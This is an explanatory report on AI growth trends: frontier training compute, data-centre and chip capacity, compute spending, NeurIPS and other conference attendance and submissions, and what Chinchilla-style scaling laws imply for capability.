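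The largest sites have grown faster since then. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year. Colossus 2, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 7.5 times the capacity of Colossus in March 2025. That is ahead of Pilz and colleagues' extrapolation, which gave 500,000 for June 2026 and 1 million for June 2027. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, a level the extrapolation did not reach until mid-2027.

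A site of this size could support a much larger training run than Grok 4. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would complete the following in 100 days:

1.5 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP

That is ten times Grok 4's estimated compute, and roughly what the frontier would reach at the end of 2026 if it grew 5× a year from Grok 4. But SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so it may not be able to use the whole site for one run.

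### World capacity: stock and flow

Stanford HAI estimates that the computing power of the world's AI chips totaled 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after growing 3.3× a year since 2022. This estimate is a running total of chips sold, whereas Epoch AI tracks the computing power of the chips sold in each quarter. That quarterly figure grew about 6× in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024.

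The two rates are compatible, because the total stock of chips keeps growing faster than sales for a while after sales growth slows. Stanford HAI's series has 6.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, of which 5.3 million were new that year. If sales then grew 2.5×, they would have added 13.3 million in 2025 and brought the stock to 20.2 million, 2.9 times its 2024 level. With another year of the same sales growth, the stock would grow 2.6×, and its annual growth would gradually settle at 2.5× if sales kept growing at that rate.

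This calculation gives about 20 million for the end of 2025 instead of 17.1 million. The lower figure is almost certainly incomplete. Stanford HAI's total rises by 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but by only 0.5 million in the fourth, presumably because most of that quarter's sales data hadn't yet arrived. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the later estimate of roughly 20 million. Not all of these chips were running. Epoch AI puts operational capacity at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two.

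The 3.3× rate matches the growth in Stanford HAI's series measured from the end of 2023, but the series grows 3.9× a year when measured from the end of 2022. Chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei enter the data only in 2024, which makes the early growth look faster than it was.

Growth may have slowed again in 2026, but the signs Epoch AI sees aren't statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. But Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled its shipments from the second to the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its third-quarter shipments came to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than the world's stock at the end of 2023.

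### How chip sales are inferred

Chipmakers don't consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number mainly from revenue and prices. It uses company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports to split a chipmaker's revenue between chip models, then divides each model's revenue by its average price. For instance, $34 billion of revenue from H100s at $34,000 each would mean a million chips.

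The estimates are most certain for Nvidia, which reports its revenue from AI computing and has disclosed total shipments for two generations of chips. For Google's chips, Epoch AI relies on Broadcom's accounts. The estimates are least certain for Amazon's chips, where known data centres set a minimum but the central estimate is based on indirect evidence. Most of the 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median.

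Companies' financial quarters often don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assumes constant sales within each period. This makes the timing less accurate when sales are rising quickly. Epoch AI also doesn't account for chip retirements, but this has little effect so far because chips sold in 2024 and 2025 make up over 90% of Stanford HAI's total.

### What training and computing cost

The cost of training a frontier model has been rising by about 3.5× a year, according to Epoch AI. This is consistent with the other trends, since cost should grow 3.4× to 3.7× a year if compute grows 5× a year and each dollar buys 1.35 to 1.49 times as much compute as the year before. Pilz and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Cottier and colleagues of 2.4× a year. Over five years, cost would grow about 525-fold at the higher rate and 80-fold at the lower one.

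AI companies spend much more on compute in total than on any single run. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, as Epoch AI notes. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives growth rates of 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI.

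Anthropic's latest spending partly reflects high prices. Demand exceeded its capacity, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its usual rates, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Its computing power has probably grown less than its spending as a result. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their accounts differently. When a cloud provider sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the computing, whereas OpenAI did not pay for it under similar arrangements before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

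### Training runs, experiments and customers

A company divides its compute between final training runs, experiments and running finished models. Anthropic's accounts show this split most clearly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates it from the company's filing to sell shares to the public.

| Use of Anthropic's compute, first half of 2026 | Cost | Share |
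|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $5.93 billion | 66% |

A year earlier, serving customers took up to 44%. Over the following year, revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold, so Anthropic could put more of its compute into research.

The last row of the table combines final runs with experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude, but the final run's share can be roughly estimated for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and between $200 million and $500 million on pre-training GPT-4.5. One of the most expensive runs of its time therefore took only about 4–10% of a year's research compute budget.

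At the end of 2025, OpenAI's entire computing capacity could have matched the largest known training run, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in less than nine days if its chips ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak. This calculation uses Epoch AI's conversion of the 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity that OpenAI disclosed into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

Training compute can therefore grow faster than a company's total capacity for several years if the company uses a larger share of that capacity for its final runs. It can also stall while capacity grows. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, yet GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

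### Limits on power and chips

Pilz and colleagues consider power the most likely constraint. The 9 gigawatts in their extrapolation for 2030 is about the output of nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial site uses. A site of that size would need permits, grid equipment and the consent of local residents. Developers can avoid needing so much power in one place by spreading a training run over several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. Power at a single site therefore limits the size of a data centre more than the size of a run.

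Spreading the load doesn't reduce the total power needed. Stanford HAI estimates that AI data centres had 29.6 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand. The chips' rated power accounts for 11.8 gigawatts, and Stanford HAI multiplied this by about 2.5 to include cooling, networking and other equipment. Epoch AI uses a factor of roughly two, which would give about 24 gigawatts.

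Chip production looks less restrictive for any single project. Pilz and colleagues expect factories to make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, so a supercomputer with 2 million of them would use between 1% and 27% of that year's output. The range is wide because they combined an uncertain estimate of current production with growth of 1.3× to 2× a year.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor, and advanced packaging, the step that joins the two. Manufacturing the processors themselves was not the bottleneck, so new processor factories alone would not have helped much.

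### Limits on money and market share

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 20–30% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The share is probably still under half with the frontier teams at Google and Meta included. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other services. Leading developers can therefore increase their compute faster than the world's total grows for a while by taking over capacity from others. Anthropic did this when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI.

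Such gains cannot continue indefinitely. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic had about 20% of world capacity. Epoch AI calculates that if their capacity grows 4× a year and world capacity grows 3×, their share will reach about 80% within five years. If world capacity growth slows to 2.5× a year, the current growth rate of chip sales, they would need all of it after about three and a half years. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

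Speeding up the supply would be extremely expensive. Epoch AI puts investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading developers had no room left to expand, continued growth of 4× a year would require this sum to more than double every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that, as of June 2026, five of the big cloud companies were already on course for their investment to exceed the cash earned by their operations by the third quarter.

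Money seems less pressing for individual developers in the short run. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's later figures support this for about the next year. It has committed about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, but only $70 billion is due within 12 months. It held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

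Paying the rest depends on revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Over the first three quarters of 2026, its quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion and then to $16.8 billion. Revenue was still growing very fast, but growth slowed from a factor of 2.5 in the second quarter to 1.4 in the third.

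Serving customers also takes chips that could be used for training. Anthropic reports that demand exceeds its available compute, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes demand for tokens as growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. A company that expects to earn more from serving customers than from a larger training run has a reason to postpone the run.

### Growth until 2030

Epoch AI expects the current trends in training compute, power and cost to continue through 2030. The evidence is strong for the first part of that period. The largest data centre is ahead of the 2025 extrapolation, developers have contracts for far more capacity, and final training runs use a small share of the capacity they already have. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about 2.5 times as many as Colossus 2 has today.

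Even these plans imply slower growth. Going from 1.5 million to 3.7 million in 14 months is 2.2× a year, compared with 3.3× a year since 2024. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a much larger site due to open by early 2028 would probably already be under construction and known. OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will grow 2.5× a year, down from 3×.

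The cost trend is harder to extend. Training Grok 4 cost roughly $500 million in 2025, and if costs grew 3.5× a year, a single training run would cost about $260 billion in 2030. That is more than half the $500 billion that OpenAI planned in 2025 to spend on its entire Stargate data-centre programme over four years.

Training compute will probably keep growing quickly until 2030, but 5× a year looks too high for the whole period. Without further growth in training time, the 5× trend becomes 3.6×. If the number of chips and their speed also grow only at the rates Epoch AI measured from 2018, training compute would grow 2.4× a year. From mid-2027 to mid-2030, growth of 5× a year would multiply training compute by 125, 3.6× by 47 and 2.4× by 14.

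## Conference attendance and the size of the research community

Conference attendance, the third trend, is a rough measure of the size of the research community, since it leaves out researchers who don't attend. Attendance at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, rose from 1,354 in 2010 to about 26,400 in 2025. It grew by about 22% a year, far more slowly than training compute.

### NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

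Machine learning researchers publish much of their best-known work at conferences instead of in journals. They submit a paper several months ahead for other researchers to review and, if it is accepted, present it at the meeting, usually beside a poster.

The three leading general conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, known as NIPS until 2018), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). NeurIPS dates from 1987 and usually meets in December. ICML is older and usually meets in July. ICLR began in 2013 with a focus on deep learning. Any growth rate measured from its early years mostly reflects a new conference becoming established.

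Many attendees have no paper to present. NeurIPS sells tickets to the general public and runs an exposition on machine learning in practice. In 2025 it had about five registrants for every paper accepted to its main programme. Some of them were co-authors or had work in the workshops, but attendance figures count students looking for jobs and company recruiters in the same way as researchers.

### The official series

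NeurIPS (2025) lists attendance back to 2010 in a fact sheet for its 39th conference. The last column is calculated from the list.

| Year | Location | Attendance | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Vancouver | 1,354 | – |
| 2011 | Granada | 1,452 | +7% |
| 2012 | Lake Tahoe | 1,676 | +15% |
| 2013 | Lake Tahoe | 1,994 | +19% |
| 2014 | Montreal | 2,581 | +29% |
| 2015 | Montreal | 3,852 | +49% |
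| 2016 | Barcelona | 5,231 | +36% |
| 2017 | Long Beach | 8,008 | +53% |
| 2018 | Montreal | 8,648 | +8% |
| 2019 | Vancouver | 13,000 | +50% |
| 2020 | Online | 22,823 | +76% |
| 2021 | Online | 17,091 | −25% |
| 2022 | New Orleans | 15,390 | −10% |
| 2023 | New Orleans | 16,382 | +6% |
| 2024 | Vancouver | 19,756 | +21% |
| 2025 | San Diego and Mexico City | 26,382 | +34% |

The average growth rate over a period of n years is

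(last value / first value)^(1/n) − 1

For 2010 to 2025, this gives (26,382 / 1,354)^(1/15) − 1, or 22% a year. The average hides two very different periods:

| Period | Total growth | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2025 | 19.5× | 22% | 3.5 years |
| 2012–2019 | 7.8× | 34% | 2.4 years |
| 2019–2025 | 2.0× | 12.5% | 5.9 years |

Attendance at the conference grew fastest in the seven years after AlexNet. Growth since 2019 has been much slower on average. Attendance rose only 6% a year from 2019 to 2023, then 27% a year from 2023 to 2025, almost as fast as in the 2010s.

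All of these rates are far below the growth in training compute. Attendance grew fivefold from 2015 to 2024, while the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold every year. From 2010 to 2025, attendance rose about 20-fold. At Epoch AI's rate of 4.4× a year for notable models, training compute would have risen more than 4 billion-fold. Attendance has also grown more slowly than the speed of a single chip, which has risen 1.6× a year. Even in its fastest long stretch, attendance grew 34% a year, less than the 41% a year of Moore's law.

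### Sold-out venues

Attendance at a physical conference can't exceed the number of places, so the official figure is the smaller of two numbers:

attendance = min(people who want to come, places available)

When the conference sells out, attendance depends on the venue's capacity, not on how many people wanted to go. Tickets for the 2018 conference sold out in about 12 minutes, and in 2019 the organisers allocated places by lottery. Limited capacity probably explains why attendance rose only 8% in 2018 and then 50% in 2019, since interest in machine learning is unlikely to have grown so unevenly. Attendance grew an average of 27% a year over the two years, which is a better guide to growth in interest than either year alone, though still too low if many people failed to get a ticket.

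IntuitionLabs, an AI consultancy, reports that the 2025 conference sold out too. The second site in Mexico City is an even clearer case of capacity determining attendance. NeurIPS (2025) planned it for about 500 people, and 463 registered.

### Online and hybrid years

The 2020 conference took place entirely online because of the pandemic, and attendance jumped by 76%. Nobody had to travel or get a visa, and venue size did not limit attendance. Attendance then fell by a third between 2020 and 2022 as the novelty wore off and the meeting returned to New Orleans, though the number of machine learning researchers surely did not fall by that much.

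Because of the online years, the measured growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. Attendance grew 3% a year from 2020 to 2025, but 20% a year from 2022 to 2025. Comparing 2019 with 2025 is fairer because both conferences took place mainly in person, but it isn't exact, since the 2025 total includes 2,366 online registrations. Without those, growth since 2019 is about 11% or 12% a year.

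The official list marks 2024 as a hybrid year but gives only a city for 2022 and 2023, so it isn't clear whether those two totals include people who joined online. For 2024, IntuitionLabs puts attendance in Vancouver at about 16,000, while the official total is 19,756. If both figures are right, almost one in five participants was online that year, and in-person attendance rose by roughly half in 2025, much more than the 34% in the table.

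There is also a small error somewhere in the 2025 figures. The fact sheet gives about 24,500 registrations for San Diego, 463 for Mexico City and 2,366 online:

24,500 + 463 + 2,366 = 27,329

The stated total, 26,382, is 947 lower. For it to be right, San Diego would need to have had about 23,550 registrations. The San Diego figure looks like a round estimate, so it is the more likely source of the discrepancy, but some people may have registered in two categories. The discrepancy hardly affects the trend. Growth since 2019 is 13.2% a year with the higher total and 12.5% with the stated one. The fact sheet also calls the 2025 figures registrations and the earlier ones attendance, and some people who register don't attend.

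### Three sites in 2026

Attendance in 2026 will be even harder to compare with earlier years, because the conference will have three sites for the first time. NeurIPS (2026) has scheduled the main meeting in Sydney for 6 to 12 December, with satellites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December. Many people who would not fly to Australia can reach Atlanta or Paris, so attendance could rise without any growth in the research community.

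The rules for allocating places also affect attendance counts. NeurIPS (2026) guarantees one place for each accepted paper in its core tracks, and other co-authors have to register with the general public, first come, first served. People who miss out can join the waiting list for only one site, and the organisers partly randomise the order of each list. An author who has registered for one city but has to present in another must cancel and register again. A count that includes cancelled registrations would count that author twice.

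Each accepted workshop contribution also comes with a reserved place. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, 454 of them valid, and accepted 102 workshops, compared with 63 across the two sites in 2025. More rooms in more cities therefore bring in more workshops, which bring in more people.

Demand has been lower than these arrangements suggest. NeurIPS (2026) went through the reserved places and waiting lists for Sydney and Atlanta, then reopened registration to the public for the remaining places. The final count at those two sites may, unusually, reflect how many people wanted to attend.

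A political dispute may reduce attendance at NeurIPS. In March 2026 the conference's submission rules excluded institutions on a broad American sanctions list. The organisers later called this a mistake. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the China Computer Federation called on researchers to boycott submissions and to stop providing services to the conference. The day NeurIPS apologised, the China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop taking funding applications from scholars who wanted to attend. China produces more AI publications than any other country, so a lasting boycott would lower attendance and submissions at NeurIPS without reducing the amount of research.

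### The total for all major conferences

People can switch from one conference to another, so total attendance across many conferences is in principle a better measure of the research community's size than attendance at one. Stanford HAI reports a total attendance of 101,120 in 2025 at the conferences it tracks. NeurIPS accounts for 26% of that.

| Conference | Main subject | Attendance in 2025 |
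|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 26,380 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 11,040 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 9,380 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 8,000 |
| IROS | Robotics | 8,000 |
| ICCV | Computer vision | 7,730 |
| ICRA | Robotics | 7,010 |
| ACL | Language | 6,330 |
| AAAI | AI in general | 6,290 |
| EMNLP | Language | 6,240 |
| IJCAI | AI in general | 2,370 |
| Six smaller conferences | Various | 2,370 |

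Stanford HAI's text lists 16 conferences and leaves out ACL, but the rows above add up to about 101,100 only with ACL included, and to about 94,800 without it. The total therefore appears to cover 17 conferences. The text also describes a rise in attendance in 2024, although the charts run to 2025, and names NeurIPS, CVPR and ICML as the largest conferences, although ICLR was second in 2025. The text was probably carried over from the previous edition.

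The 2025 total includes nearly 8,000 people from ICCV, which takes place only in odd-numbered years. ECCV, the European conference held in even-numbered years, isn't on the list, so the 2024 total has no equivalent. Comparing 2025 with 2023 avoids this problem.

The total also counts visits rather than people, so it includes a researcher who went to ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2025 three times. If the average participant went to two of these conferences, 101,120 visits would mean about 50,000 people. Growth in the total could come from more researchers or from the same researchers attending more conferences.

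Stanford HAI also advises caution because conference organisers report that exact online attendance is difficult to measure, and its figures combine in-person, online and hybrid participation. It attributes a large spike at ICML in 2021 to the online format. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026), which republishes the series, likewise warns that online and hybrid formats can raise participation and make years hard to compare. Some figures also look like round estimates, such as the 8.00 thousand listed for both ICML and IROS.

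### Submitted papers

Counting paper submissions avoids several of these problems, because a submission needs no ticket, hotel or visa and isn't limited by the size of the venue. Submissions are also a better measure of the community's growth from 2020 to 2025. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) shows them rising from 9,467 to 21,575 over that period, or 18% a year. Attendance grew only 3% a year, because the 2020 conference was online and its attendance figure was inflated.

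The number of accepted papers follows a similar trend as long as the acceptance rate is stable. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers to its main track in 2025, or 24.5% of submissions, which is close to the rate in earlier years. The organisers had room for more papers and report that space played a negligible role in their decisions.

However, adding up submissions across conferences can count the same paper several times. About 16,300 papers failed to get into NeurIPS in 2025, and many were probably revised and submitted to ICLR or ICML next. As the field becomes more competitive, a paper may also need more attempts to be accepted, so submissions could rise without any extra research.

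Some of the growth comes from people who were already doing research elsewhere. The programme chairs describe a community that keeps widening, with newcomers from fields as different as statistical physics and psychology. A physicist who starts sending papers to NeurIPS instead of a physics journal adds to the number of machine learning researchers but not to the number of scientists. An estimate of how much effort goes into AI should include that person. But the newcomer may be applying machine learning to physics, which adds little to the effort to build more capable AI systems.

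### Published papers

Publication counts cover far more of the field than conference attendance does. Stanford HAI counted roughly 102,000 AI publications in computer science in 2013 and about 258,000 in 2024. This is growth of 8.8% a year, compared with 23% a year for NeurIPS attendance over the same period. Publications grew more slowly in 2024, by 6.3%.

Much of the gap comes from what each number includes. Stanford HAI takes English-language papers from OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, and uses software to identify those about AI from their titles, abstracts and similar information. Its count includes robotics, logic, evolutionary computation and other subjects that were well established before the deep learning boom. If researchers in those subjects switched to neural networks, NeurIPS would have grown but the total number of AI publications would not. The two rates are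 compatible because machine learning has grown partly by drawing researchers from other areas of AI, while the field as a whole grew more slowly.

Papers also differ greatly in how much work they take, yet a minor variation on an old method adds as much to a simple count as the paper that introduced the transformer. Conference papers fell from 37% of AI publications in 2013 to about 24% in 2024. Part of the drop may come from a delay in the records, because many papers appear on preprint sites before they appear at a conference.

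The more serious problem is that companies publish much less of their work than universities do. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 that Stanford HAI counts, but only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024. It also produced fewer of each year's 100 most-cited papers, falling from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024. Publication counts therefore largely miss the people who train the largest models, and more so than a few years ago. If a university researcher moves to a frontier developer and stops publishing, the count falls even though that person's work may now use far more compute.

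### Counting people

Counting researchers directly requires deciding who qualifies as one. A student with a single workshop paper and an engineer who keeps a training run going at OpenAI both contribute to AI research in some sense. An author count includes only the student, while a count based on job titles may include only the engineer, along with many people who build ordinary products with AI. Stanford HAI's figures on AI talent, for example, cover researchers and developers together. Author counts also depend on software to distinguish people who share a name and to recognise when one person publishes under several names.

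The number of NeurIPS reviewers gives a rough minimum for the size of the research community. For the 2025 main programme, the chairs thank 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs (who oversee groups of papers) and 199 senior area chairs, a total of 22,380 people. The conference's fact sheet lists 24,146 in the same three roles, perhaps because it includes the smaller tracks. Most of these people have enough experience to judge a research paper, so they are a better sample of the research community than ticket holders.

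Even this number has become less reliable as the conference has grown. The chairs had to recruit more area chairs from people who nominated themselves, and they warn that less experienced reviewers may now handle some papers. They have also had to guard against fake reviewer accounts and groups of reviewers who collude. The community is certainly larger than 22,000, since many active researchers do not review for NeurIPS in a given year, but there is no way to tell from the reviewer figures how much larger.

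No single measure is good enough. For academic machine learning, the number of submissions to one conference is probably the best guide to research effort up to about 2022, because each one takes real work and there is no fixed limit on how many can be submitted. Attendance is a worse measure in nearly every respect, though attendance figures go back further and are easy to find. For the frontier developers, all the public counts are poor measures, and the number of research staff at each company would be more useful.

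The choice of measure matters less when comparing the research community's growth with that of compute. Publications grew about 9% a year, attendance since 2019 about 12–13%, and submissions 18%. Even if the community grew at double the highest of these rates, or 36% a year, it would grow almost fivefold in five years, while training compute at 5× a year would grow about 3,100-fold.

### Papers written with AI

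Language models are now weakening the link between papers and people. The number of submissions depends on two things:

submissions = active researchers × submissions per researcher

where co-authors share the credit for a paper. For most of the period since 2010, it was reasonable to assume that the second factor changed slowly. A model that drafts text, writes code and searches the literature can raise it quickly. If each researcher submitted 5% more papers every year, growth of 18% in submissions would mean growth of only about 12% in researchers.

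NeurIPS (2026) requires papers in its position paper track, which is for arguments rather than new results, to be substantially human-written. It allows AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The track's chairs call the use of AI to write papers an "acute risk" to peer review. They accept that careful use of AI can make researchers more productive, but see little benefit in using it to write papers that argue a case.

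Language models have made papers much easier to write, but judging one still takes an expert several hours. The effort of writing a plausible paper used to keep most careless work from being submitted. Now someone with little to report can produce several submissions that each need a handful of reviewers, which may make submission counts a poorer measure of the size of the research community. NeurIPS is running an experiment with AI reviewing this year. If models take over part of that work, the number of reviewers will become a poorer measure too.

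Not all AI-assisted papers are padding. A researcher may spend months on experiments and then have a model write up the results, and software that detects AI-written text can't distinguish this from a paper with no real research behind it. Some of the extra papers will also contain good research that would not otherwise have been done. Submissions may therefore remain a rough measure of research output but become a worse measure of how many people contributed to it. A sudden rise in NeurIPS submissions after 2025 would be doubtful evidence that the research community had grown.

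### Attendance in earlier booms

AI conferences had grown quickly once before, in the 1980s, when companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that reason with hand-written rules. AAAI and IJCAI, the main AI conferences of the time, by most accounts each drew several thousand people at the height of the boom in the mid-1980s. Attendance shrank in the years after the market for expert systems collapsed.

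The history of neural networks suggests that attendance did not track progress, because research that would later matter a great deal was growing while the big conferences lost their audience. In 1986, researchers popularised backpropagation, a method of working back through a network's layers that developers still use in training. NIPS held its first meeting the following year. Paper Copilot, a website of conference statistics, lists 90 accepted papers for 1987 and 144 for 1991, a rise of 60% while enthusiasm for AI was fading. This is limited evidence, since the organisers decide how many papers to accept and most of the rise came between 1989 and 1990.

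OpenAI found that training compute kept rising slowly through the booms and winters in AI funding. Attendance at the main conferences followed the funding and excitement of the 1980s much more closely than compute did.

NeurIPS attendance also fell between 2020 and 2022, by a third. This smaller fall had a different cause, the return from online to in-person meetings, but it too came during rapid technical progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the 2022 conference.

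In the 1980s, AAAI and IJCAI drew many visitors from companies that wanted to sell or buy expert systems, and most of those visitors never did research. NeurIPS now attracts many commercial visitors too, but its submissions have grown quickly alongside its ticket sales, which is hard to explain by enthusiasm alone. Even so, the 34% rise in attendance in 2025 is a poor reason to conclude that AI progress had sped up, just as a fall would be a poor reason to conclude that it had stopped.

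## What more compute and more researchers do for capability

More training compute makes a language model better at predicting text, and a simple formula describes by how much. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each and fitted this scaling law to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

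L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^−2, or 14%. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The term A/N^α is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the error due to its limited training data. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

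### What a hundredfold increase in compute achieves

Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. Minimising the loss for a given C gives the best split:

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published α and β, the three exponents are 0.45, 0.55 and −0.154. If compute rises a hundredfold, the best model has about 8 times as many parameters and trains on about 12.5 times as many tokens. Its reducible loss is

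100^−0.154 ≈ 0.49

times what it was before, so a hundredfold increase removes about half of the reducible error. Removing half of the remainder takes another hundredfold increase. At 5× a year, each of these steps takes 2.9 years.

The split of compute between parameters and tokens also matters. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most extra compute to make models larger, with 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens for every tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the same compute, it did better on a wide range of tests than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

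### The corrected fit

The published constants turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the same formula.

| Fit | E | A | B | α | β | Reducible loss after 100× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 49% |
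| Corrected, 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 44% |

Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. They had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical dataset. At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants imply about 20, which agrees with Chinchilla itself and with the two other methods in the same paper.

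The formula's advice on splitting a compute budget between parameters and tokens has held up better than its predictions of loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that when α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with compute. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula predicts loss less accurately as the gap in compute grows between the models used for the fit and the model being predicted.

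Many developers now deliberately depart from the best split between model size and training text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given training budget, but a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. By the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss with 2.6 times as many tokens. Training would take 30% more compute, but each answer would take half as much, so a developer with millions of users would use less compute overall.

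### Why lower loss is not the same as skill

The corrected formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the typical probability of the correct token rises only from 13.5% to 13.9%. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher. A model with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute would have a loss of about 1.89, just 4% lower than Chinchilla's, but the formula doesn't predict what that model could do.

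One reason is that loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them have little to do with any particular skill. The few tokens that determine whether a proof is correct barely affect the average. Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time succeeds in 61%.

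Benchmarks also distort how large an improvement appears. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) treat a score as an S-shaped function of the difference between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. As capability increases, scores stay close to zero at first, then rise quickly, then level off near 100%. The same improvement can therefore barely change the score on one benchmark and raise it sharply on another.

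### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

The scaling law describes what more compute does when methods are fixed, but methods also improve. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers can reach the same performance with half the training compute. The simplest way to measure it is to train newer models to an older model's performance and compare the compute used. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency grew 1.7× a year.

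*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the gain for language models statistically, using 231 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. It fits a modified scaling law in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year. In the paper's preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×), which people often round to 3×.

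This method can't easily separate better algorithms from more compute, because algorithms improved while compute grew. It also can't distinguish better algorithms from better data.

Ho and Denain's team took a different approach with benchmark scores. Within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, the training recipe stays the same and only the scale changes, so the differences show what compute does by itself. On their capability scale, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 on average. Frontier models improved by a further 0.297 a year that compute did not explain. Dividing one by the other converts this into compute:

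e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

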